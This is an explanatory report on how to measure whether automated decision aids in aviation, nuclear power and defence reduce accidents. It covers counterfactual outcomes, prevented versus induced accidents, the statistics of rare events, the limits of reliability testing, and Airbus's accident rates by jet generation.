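# Do automated decision aids reduce accidents? Measuring the effect of AI components in aviation, nuclear and defence systems

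## What is compared, and why half of it cannot be seen

A decision aid is a system that warns, advises or acts for a human operator in a safety-critical task, where a mistake can kill people. Airlines, nuclear power plants and armed forces have relied on such aids for decades. Most of the older ones follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer ones may consist partly or wholly of an AI component, meaning a system that learned its behaviour from data.

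Operators install automated decision aids largely to reduce accidents. An aid can prevent an accident that would have happened without it, but it can also cause one that would not have. Investigators report on the accidents an aid causes, but a prevented accident usually looks the same as normal operation, which makes it hard to tell whether aids reduce accidents overall.

### Three decision aids

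Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, a rule-based aid against mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how it works in a 2011 booklet. The unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses a series of replies to compute another aircraft's distance and closing speed, then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time until the two aircraft are closest. Two jets ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds. When the time runs short, the crew gets a traffic advisory, which helps them look for the other aircraft. If the threat persists, they get a resolution advisory, which recommends a vertical manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that they do not advise both crews to climb.

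In an older reactor control room, each gauge shows one sensor, and the operators combine the readings in their heads. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes a display that combines some of the readings for them. It detects abnormal conditions, diagnoses the fault, predicts how the plant will behave and recommends a response. One of its warnings concerned a turbine control valve, because the turbine pressure did not match the valve's position and the steam flow. Three licensed crews tried the system in a full-scale simulator.

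A missile-warning system collects signals from ground radars and from infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of rocket engines. Its computers check whether the signals look like a launch and, if they do, alert duty officers, who may have only minutes to judge the alert. The bad outcome can come from a missed attack or from a false alarm that leads a state to retaliate.

These aids leave different amounts of the decision to a person. A traffic advisory gives a warning, a resolution advisory recommends an action, and a reactor protection system shuts the reactor down itself when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI in a similar way. Its Level 1 covers assistance to humans, and its Level 2 includes systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, called advanced automation, the human may be remote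 or absent. These differences matter for measurement because a warning can change the outcome only through what somebody does in response.

### One flight, two outcomes

Every flight, year of a plant's operation and international crisis has two possible outcomes, one with the aid and one without. Only one of them happens. The other, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same flight, plant or crisis if the aid had been absent (or present).

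Y(1) is a flight's outcome with the aid and Y(0) is its outcome without it, where an accident counts as 1 and a safe landing as 0. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated population and period, and a negative number means the aid reduces accidents. The population has to be stated because a collision warning will reduce accidents more over a busy terminal area than over an empty ocean, and we can infer little about one from the average effect in the other.

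Raw accident counts will not give this average, because fleets differ in exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could happen. Analysts measure exposure in flights, flight hours or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Suppose aircraft with an aid have 4 accidents in 20 million flights, and aircraft without it have 2 in 4 million. The equipped fleet has twice as many accidents, but its rate is 0.2 per million flights, compared with 0.5 for the other fleet. Dividing the rate with the aid by the rate without it gives the risk ratio, here 0.4. A ratio below 1 indicates that the aid helps.

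The aid may not explain the difference in outcomes, because the compared groups may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. This is called confounding, and TCAS II is an example. After a DC-9 and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required the system on certain aircraft. The FAA rule that followed covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, but not general aviation. Comparing equipped with unequipped aircraft therefore largely means comparing airline crews with private pilots. The best remedy is to assign the aid at random, which researchers can do in a simulator but not in a real nuclear crisis.

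### Prevented and induced accidents

Take some invented numbers. Without an aid, a million flights would produce 10 accidents. With it, 7 of those accidents do not happen and 3 happen anyway. Another 2 flights, which would have landed safely, crash because of the aid. Every flight falls into one of four groups:

| | Lands safely with the aid | Crashes with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Would land safely without it** | Safe either way: 999,988 | Induced: 2 |
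| **Would crash without it** | Prevented: 7 | Accident either way: 3 |

Five accidents remain, the 3 that the aid did not prevent and the 2 that it induced. The net saving is 7 prevented minus 2 induced, or 5, and the risk ratio is 0.5, so the aid has halved the number of accidents.

The accident files for the same year contain five crashes. If the investigators do their job perfectly, they will attribute two of them to the aid. The seven accidents that the aid prevented are among the 999,995 flights that landed, and most of them look like any other flight. Somebody who reads only the files will conclude that the aid caused two crashes and prevented none. The other three crashes would have happened anyway, but they may make the aid look even worse, because it was on board and did not help.

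Even a perfect experiment would not recover the whole table. If a million flights with the aid had 5 accidents, and a million without it that matched in every other respect had 10, the experiment would establish that the aid halves the risk. But the aid could have prevented 5 accidents and induced none, or prevented 10 and induced 5. The experiment measures only the difference between the number prevented and the number induced.

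Statisticians call the sorting of cases by their pair of outcomes principal stratification. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses it to estimate how a risk score affects judges' decisions for arrestees at different levels of risk. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies the induced group directly, for aids that narrow an expert's choice to a short list of likely answers. If the list omits the right answer, an expert who would have found it alone may fail. The paper shows how to calculate how often this happens, but only under added assumptions about how people's answers change with the list. In data from two studies with human subjects, it also finds a trade-off between accuracy and this harm, so tuning an aid for the best average accuracy can mean accepting more induced errors.

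Whether it is acceptable for an aid to cause two accidents while preventing seven is partly a moral question. Different people are affected, and a regulator may reasonably give more weight to those the aid harms than to those it saves. But the net figure is the right measure of whether fewer people die.

Actual estimates follow the same pattern. Safety studies that the FAA describes found that TCAS II would induce some critical near mid-air collisions, but that the total number of near mid-air collisions would be less than a tenth of the number without it. These figures come from modelling, and they use near misses as a proxy for collisions.

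### Why a test of the aid alone is not enough

It is tempting to skip all this and test the aid directly. If its advice is right 99% of the time, surely it helps?

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested that assumption in a courtroom. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, had to decide whether to release arrestees on their own recognizance or demand cash bail. In randomly selected hearings, the judge also received a risk assessment and a recommendation that a fixed formula derived from it. When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions matched it in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but not the judges' error rate. The researchers also estimated that the recommendations alone would have tended to do worse than the judges.

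The result can go the other way. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found evidence that human screeners and an algorithm complement each other. Neither study involves an aircraft or a reactor, so the size of the effects should not be carried over to those settings. But the studies do show that the quality of the advice and the quality of the decisions need to be measured separately.

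In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours with the display hidden from the pilots, according to the FAA. Such a test can establish how often alerts occur and whether they are sensible, but not how crews respond to them. To find that out, Piedmont flew an upgraded version in 1987 with the display in view. Once the system was in wide use, monitoring found pilots who ignored resolution advisories, responded late or went the wrong way. The system protects significantly less when pilots do not respond as it was designed for them to. In the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of the advisory.

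Safety engineers make this point more generally. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A system can be safe with an unreliable part if something else catches that part's errors, and accidents can happen even when every part works to specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI benchmarks and recalls a case from conventional automation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use on the 737 MAX-8. The system differed on the new aircraft in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

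An aid can also cause harm far from where it is used. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. An AI system analyses maintenance records at a power plant and recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the reactor's safety systems have to respond more often than they should. Testing the maintenance software on its own data would not reveal this effect.

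The comparison therefore has to be between whole systems of people, equipment and procedures, one with the aid and one without. It includes the aid's effects on its users, such as automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag.

### The right comparator

In the invented example, five aircraft crash with the aid, and ten would have crashed without it, so the aid is a large success. This comparison should inform a decision, rather than one with a standard of zero accidents, because no available option would prevent every crash.

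"No aid at all" can also be the wrong comparator. Airliners already have TCAS II, so a new collision-avoidance system with an AI component would have to outperform it. Suppose the existing rule-based aid cuts accidents from 10 to 5, and the new one would cut them to 6. The new one has a risk ratio of 0.6 compared with no aid but 1.2 compared with the existing aid, so replacing the existing aid with it would increase accidents.

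Regulators tend to make similar comparisons. EASA expects its proposed rules on AI trustworthiness to "maintain the current level of safety", so the baseline is present-day operation. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper notes that engineering standards favour the simplest technology that will do the job, so the realistic alternative to an AI component may be simple conventional equipment. The alternative may also be a person doing hazardous work. For an AI system that takes over such work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material), the regulators weigh possible damage to the box against the radiation dose that workers would otherwise receive.

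Comparing an AI system with a baseline requires evidence of how well the baseline performs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often defend an AI system as "no worse than baseline" when the baseline is a human or automated process that nobody has formally certified. If nobody knows how often the existing process fails, the claim means little.

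### What carries over from rules to AI components

Most of the long safety records concern rule-based automation, but the arithmetic above also applies to components that learn. Their effect should still depend on crews, because a pilot who distrusts an advisory will ignore it however the machine produced it. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper predicts that users of AI will show both distrust and complacency, and that established defences, such as redundancy and the separation of independent systems, will remain useful.

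The size of these human effects is less certain. The regulators write that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional system and notice when one malfunctions, whereas many AI systems give the user little information about how they produced an output.

The same opacity makes errors harder to fix. When TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Engineers traced the problem to that type of advisory and replaced it with "Level off, level off" in version 7.1. An error in a trained neural network may not be traceable to a line that engineers can rewrite. An FAA research plan identifies a related problem with certification: existing practice relies on tracing requirements in detail and repeating tests, which is not feasible for many AI technologies.

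Updates also weaken the link between past and future performance. TCAS's record covers several versions, but each stayed unchanged for years. The three nuclear regulators warn that when AI systems adapt to new data, earlier confirmation of their performance can quickly become obsolete. Lee and colleagues add that an outside supplier may change a model without the owner's control. How much updates matter depends largely on the design. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may get worse. A learned component can build up a record much as TCAS did, until someone retrains it.

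Trained models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Rule-based aids have blind spots too, but engineers can often state them in advance. For example, TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. A trained model's limits depend on its training data and are harder to write down. The nuclear regulators give the hypothetical example of a camera system that learned to spot fires in an auxiliary building and is then moved to a room full of safety equipment, where it may not work as well.

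Engineers can often work out how frequently a valve or a relay will fail. But the regulators wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the probability of failure for an AI component within a larger system. Evidence about the component's effect therefore has to come mainly from observed outcomes, which can take a very long time to gather because serious accidents are rare.

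## How many accidents a comparison needs

If an aid has to be judged by observed outcomes, there must be enough of them to distinguish a real difference from luck. Airliners now have around 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights. At that rate, one fleet can be twice as safe as another and still, by chance, have the same number of accidents for several years.

### Chance in small counts

Suppose a fleet makes n flights, and each has the same small probability p of a fatal accident. The expected number of accidents is μ = np. The actual number will vary around μ, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k accidents:

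P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

*Protocol for the 'e-Nudge trial'*, a plan for a medical trial, explains that the model suits events that are rare for any one individual and occur independently at a constant rate. Aircraft accidents roughly fit this description, but less well when a whole fleet shares a design fault, because accidents then tend to cluster.

If world jet traffic is 35.2 million flights a year and the fatal accident rate is 0.10 per million flights, μ is 3.5 fatal accidents a year. Even if safety never changes, about one year in seven will have at most one fatal accident, and about one in fifteen will have seven or more.

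Airbus counted four fatal accidents in 2024 and three in 2025. With seven accidents in two years, a difference of one is the smallest possible, so these counts are no evidence that flying became safer. Airbus warns that a single year may not reflect the long-term trend.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a count of three, the lower end is the value of μ at which three or more accidents would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which three or fewer would have that probability. This gives a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.8, so the upper end is about fourteen times the lower. A count of 100 gives an interval from 81 to 122. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is √μ, so the relative error is 1/√μ, and analysts need four times as many accidents to halve it.

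### When there have been no accidents

New aids often have no recorded accidents because they have not been in use for long. If each flight has accident probability p, the probability of n flights without an accident is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the accident probability after n trials without an accident is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

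Suppose aircraft with a new aid make 5 million flights without a fatal accident. The upper bound on their fatal accident rate is then 0.6 per million flights, six times the ordinary rate. If the aid had no effect, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no fatal accidents in that many flights. Even to show that the rate is no higher than the ordinary 0.10 per million, the fleet would need 30 million flights without a fatal accident, or about ten months of the world's jet traffic.

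### Detecting a halved accident rate

A comparison involves two accident counts, and both are subject to chance. If there are A accidents without the aid and B with it, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately √(1/A + 1/B). This error depends on the number of accidents, not the number of flights, and the smaller count contributes more to it.

The invented fleets described earlier had 4 accidents with an aid and 2 without it, and a risk ratio of 0.4 after allowing for exposure. The standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/2 + 1/4) = 0.87, which gives a 95% interval from 0.07 to 2.2. The aid might prevent more than nine in ten accidents or double them. Even 5 accidents with the aid and 10 without it, in groups of equal size, give an interval from 0.17 to 1.5, so an experiment with those counts would not show that the aid helps.

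Suppose an aid halves the fatal accident rate, from 0.10 to 0.05 per million flights, and a study compares equal numbers of flights with and without it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when none exists. They also typically want the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, to be 80%. For the study to meet both requirements, the logarithm of the true risk ratio must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.

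The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, so the standard error can be at most 0.693 / 2.80 = 0.247. If B accidents happen with the aid and 2B without it, the standard error is √(1/(2B) + 1/B), which equals 0.247 when B is about 24.5. The comparison therefore needs about 25 accidents with the aid and 49 without it. At 0.10 accidents per million flights, 49 accidents would be expected in 490 million flights. Two groups of that size require 980 million flights, or about 28 years of world jet traffic.

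*Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* contains a general formula for comparing two Poisson rates. With λ₀ as the rate without the aid and λ₁ as the rate with it, the number of flights in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/λ₀ + 1/λ₁) / (ln(λ₀/λ₁))²

With rates per million flights, this is 7.85 × (10 + 20) / 0.4805 = 490 million flights, which matches the step-by-step result. Another formula in the same paper, based on the difference between the rates instead of their ratio, gives 471 million.

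Smaller effects take far longer to detect:

| True risk ratio | Accidents without the aid | Accidents with the aid | Years of world jet traffic, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 355 | 284 | about 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,493 | 1,343 | about 850 |

The top row is rough because the approximation works poorly with as few as five accidents. The lower rows are probably the realistic ones for an AI component that would replace a good existing aid. Most aids also address only one kind of accident. If that kind makes up a twentieth of all fatal accidents, detecting that an aid has halved it takes twenty times as many flights, which is more than 500 years of traffic.

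Analysts can save some of this time by treating the old accident rate as exactly known from past records. They then need only about 16 accidents with the aid, or 327 million flights. But comparing with the past reintroduces confounding, because crews, engines and air traffic control have also changed.

### Driving to safety

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

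That assumes the cars have no fatal crashes. If their fatal crash rate is 20% below the human one, showing the improvement with 95% confidence and 80% power takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations use a known, fixed human death rate, while the actual rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

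The word "before" matters because once a large share of cars had the technology, its effect on deaths could become measurable quickly, provided that somebody had a fair comparison group. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 11 billion miles in about a day and a half. Aviation can't add flights on that scale, because the 28 years calculated above already use every jet flight in the world.

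### Proving that an aid rarely fails

Engineers could try to show only that an aid will almost never cause an accident by itself, rather than measure its average effect. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and an airliner has many critical systems.

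But testing cannot confirm that a system meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years if one copy is tested, or 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once.

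The two NASA researchers also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They did this for an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

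The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, the combined system running once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

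Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of lasting another billion.

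A good development process adds only limited confidence that a system is reliable enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its n previous uses, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight uses, this is 90%, so the chance of failure is 10%, far above one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, but there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

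There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that makes one decision a month could in theory pass the necessary tests in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. This might suit an aid that rarely has to act, although the test cases must resemble the situations it will meet in use. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. These exceptions are useful for modest reliability targets or systems that seldom make decisions, but they are little help with an aid that runs continuously in a cockpit.

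### What prior confidence can add

Engineers usually have some confidence in a design before testing it, because they have analysed it, checked parts of it mathematically and run it in simulation. Bayesian inference can combine this prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Nobody can justify a distribution in such detail, and when testing has produced no failures, the result depends heavily on which distribution is chosen.

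Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some target. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the RAND problem. Suppose the developers of a self-driving car are 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and want to claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as one. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because testing is least likely to expose such a car. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is a factor of 2.1. After n miles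 without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target rate, p/100. The car therefore needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation.

If the developers are only 10% confident at the start, the odds in favour have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1. This 171-fold increase takes 476 million miles.

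The method can cut the testing by three quarters or almost double it, depending on the prior confidence. Its weakness is that somebody has to justify the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning and can stop the vehicle, since engineers can verify such a device by established methods. It would be much harder to justify for an AI component without such a backup, because the three nuclear regulators know of no method for quantifying the component's probability of failure. The saving can also disappear if people die during testing. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while the other methods require 5 to 6.4 billion.

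Retraining the component also increases the evidence needed. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the developers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires that the tests use the same version of the software that the claim covers.

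The result also depends on the quality of the data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, even a long run without failures eventually stops increasing confidence and starts to reduce it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better logging only partly solves this, because when a monitor brakes the car and no accident follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done.

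### Counting near misses instead

Because accidents are rare, researchers often count a surrogate outcome instead, a more frequent event such as a near miss. The comparison above still needs 49 events in one group and 25 in the other, but they accumulate sooner. If there are 100 near misses for every accident, each group needs 4.9 million flights instead of 490 million, and the comparison takes just over three months of world traffic. Similarly, for road vehicles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles if the outcome is deaths, 161 million if reported injuries and 65 million if reported crashes.

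The accident rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the number of accidents per near miss, and an aid can change either. If it changes the number of accidents per near miss, the risk ratio for near misses will differ from the risk ratio for accidents, and near misses will be a misleading surrogate.

Suppose that without an aid there are 1,000 near misses and 10 collisions. An aid that warns at the last moment turns 8 of the collisions into near misses and has no other effect. Near misses rise to 1,008 and collisions fall to 2. Studying only near misses would make the aid look slightly harmful, even though it prevents 80% of collisions.

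Counting near misses can also make a harmful aid look beneficial. Suppose that an aid halves near misses from 1,000 to 500, mostly by removing mild cases that crews would have resolved anyway. Crews come to rely on it and handle the remaining cases worse, so that 3% of these lead to a collision instead of 1%. The aid appears to halve the risk, but collisions rise from 10 to 15. An aid can also change how many near misses people report, for example by sounding an alert that the crew then has to write up.

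Some safety managers have assumed that the ratio of minor to serious events is roughly fixed. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. A fixed ratio is plausible where minor and serious events have the same causes and nothing else changes. The ratio can also be measured precisely in a large population, because chance hardly affects large counts. In 2013, for example, the United States had 32,719 road deaths and 2.3 million reported road injuries, or about 70 injuries per death.

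But the road data also give reasons to doubt that such ratios hold in other settings. Motorcycles have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, some 20 times the overall rate. If crashes per death were the same for every vehicle, motorcycles would have about 4,000 reported crashes over that distance. It seems more likely that riders die in a larger share of crashes because they have no car body to protect them. The ratio also depends on whether unreported crashes are counted. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true figure of 382, which work out to 174 and 350 crashes per death.

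Safety technology can change the ratio. Better vehicle design accounts for much of the fall in the American death rate since 1994, and some design features, such as air bags, protect people in crashes that still happen. Software raises the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli describe a hypothetical system in which each version of the software fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers who assume that the versions fail independently infer that two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the mistake.

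The evidence for a stable ratio therefore comes from conditions that stay the same, but installing an aid changes those conditions. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues accept trends in disengagements, where a human driver takes over, for planning but not as a basis for safety claims. Near misses are more informative when researchers also record how close each one came to an accident, because they can then check whether the aid has changed severe cases as much as mild ones. Simulation can help estimate how many of the severe cases would have ended in a collision.

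## Accident records of aircraft with and without the technology

Airliners have made hundreds of millions of flights with each of the last two generations of cockpit technology, so analysts can compare the generations by their fatal accidents instead of relying on near misses. But nobody assigned the technology at random. Airlines and private owners chose which aircraft to buy, where to fly them and who would pilot them, and these choices all affect how often aircraft crash. All the technologies in these records are rule-based.

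### Four generations of jet

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in February 2026, covers Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers and sorts them into four generations by cockpit technology. Generation 1, from 1952, had dials and gauges. Generation 2, from 1964, had more elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles. Generation 3, from 1980, brought electronic displays, flight management computers and, progressively, terrain warnings. Generation 4 began with the Airbus A320 in 1988 and has fly-by-wire controls, in which computers process the pilot's stick inputs and send commands to the control surfaces. The computers can limit inputs that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply, a function called flight envelope protection.

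Over the ten years to 2025, generation 3 jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and generation 4 jets had 0.04, a risk ratio of 0.29. Airbus also compares particular kinds of accident since 1958. Fatal controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew flies an aircraft into the ground without losing control, was 87% less frequent in generation 3 than in generation 2. Fatal loss of control in flight was 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus attributes the first improvement to displays, flight management and terrain warnings, and the second to envelope protection.

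In these figures, "fatal" accidents include those with serious injuries but no deaths, and those that hurt only people on the ground. Without the ground-only accidents, the rates are 0.13 and 0.02, so the gap is wider.

Airbus does not give ten-year flight totals, but they can be roughly estimated. Generation 4 jets had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, and more than 293 million by the end of 2025, or about 18 million a year. They flew less at the start of the decade and much less during the pandemic, so 150 million flights in ten years is a reasonable guess. Generation 3 jets made about 14 million flights in 2025 and perhaps 130 million over the decade. At the published rates, this means about 6 fatal accidents in generation 4 and 18 in generation 3. The 95% interval for the risk ratio is then about 0.12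 to 0.73, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in accident rates.

The difference in loss-of-control accidents is even less likely to be due to chance. Generation 3 jets had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights over the decade, and generation 4 jets had none. At the generation 3 rate, 150 million flights would produce nine, and the probability of seeing none would be about 1 in 8,000. By the rule of three, the true generation 4 rate is probably below 0.02 per million flights, a third of the generation 3 rate.

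### Which crashes count

These rates exclude the deadliest crash of 2025. On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Airbus excludes accidents until the official investigation has classified them, and this one was still under investigation when the statistics were published.

The rule is neutral, but in 2025 it favoured generation 4 aircraft. Airbus counted three fatal accidents that year: a CRJ-700 collided with a military helicopter, a 747-400 freighter hit a ground vehicle, and an MD-11 freighter crashed on take-off. All three aircraft belong to generation 3, while the 787, whose crash was not counted, belongs to generation 4. The three accidents killed 83 people, less than a third as many as the 787 crash.

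Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3 with earlier 737s, although the MAX was a new aircraft. Removing its two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, makes generation 3 look safer.

Using the rough flight totals above, the rates change as follows:

| | Generation 3, per million flights | Generation 4, per million flights | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 787 crash added | 0.14 | 0.047 | 0.33 |
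| 737 MAX crashes removed | 0.123 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Both changes | 0.123 | 0.047 | 0.38 |
| 787 added, MAX crashes moved to generation 4 | 0.123 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Generation 4 still has the better accident record in every row. The flight totals are guesses, but if both were a third lower, the ratio with both changes applied would only rise from 0.38 to 0.43.

The last row is the harshest test because it counts both MAX crashes against generation 4, the aircraft with envelope protection. Airbus's categories put the MAX in the group without it. But in both crashes an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down, which is a reason to count them against automation when assessing whether cockpit automation saves lives. With the crashes moved, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 and no longer excludes a ratio of 1. This version is somewhat unfair to generation 4, because it moves the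 crashes without moving the MAX's safe flights.

All of these rates also count a crash with one serious injury the same as a crash that kills 260 people. Deaths per million flights would be closer to what passengers care about, but a single large crash can dominate that figure for years.

### Older jets fly for different airlines

Aviation became safer overall while manufacturers were improving their cockpits. Airbus lists better regulation and training among the causes, including crew resource management (training in how a crew shares information and decisions), which became standard in the 1980s. This general improvement affects the 87% and 91% figures most, because they average over each generation's whole history. About half of all generation 4 flights have taken place since 2016 and benefited from what the industry had learned by then. The comparison of 0.14 with 0.04 is better because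 both rates cover the same ten years.

Even within one decade, old and new jets do different work. Older airliners often fly cargo, as Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) notes, and two of the three generation 3 accidents in 2025 involved freighters. Accident rates also differ between operators. Members of the airline association IATA had 0.80 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2021–2025, compared with 1.27 for all airlines, according to IATA figures reproduced by Avionews. If non-members make a fifth of all flights, their rate would be about 3.2, or four times the members' rate. Some of that difference may come from the aircraft, since richer airlines can buy newer ones.

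Differences between operators could plausibly explain half of the published gap between generation 3 and generation 4 jets, but probably not all of it. Suppose weaker operators have five times the accident rate of stronger ones, and make half of generation 3 flights but only a tenth of generation 4 flights. Even if the technology had no benefit, generation 3 jets would then have 3.0 / 1.4 = 2.1 times the accident rate of generation 4 jets. The published ratio is 3.5. For operator differences alone to produce that ratio with the same shares of flights, weaker operators would need an accident rate about 18 times that of stronger ones, which is hard to believe.

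The figures for runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, also suggest that envelope protection is not the only reason generation 4 has fewer loss-of-control accidents. Fatal excursions were 60% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus has offered an overrun warning system since 2007, but only 18% of the world's fleet has it. Even if all the equipped aircraft belong to generation 4, they probably make up about a third of that generation, so the system could not have cut its excursions by more than about a third. The rest of the improvement must come from other features of newer jets, or from their crews, airlines and runways. If those factors also reduce loss of control, they account for some of the 91% reduction.

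Airbus has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. The accident data come largely from official reports and are hard to distort. But Airbus chose the categories, the exclusions and the causal explanation, and the checks above show that the categories and exclusions make a moderate difference. The figures are good evidence that newer jets are safer as a package and fairly good evidence that envelope protection contributes, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how much it contributes.

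### Electronic displays in light aircraft

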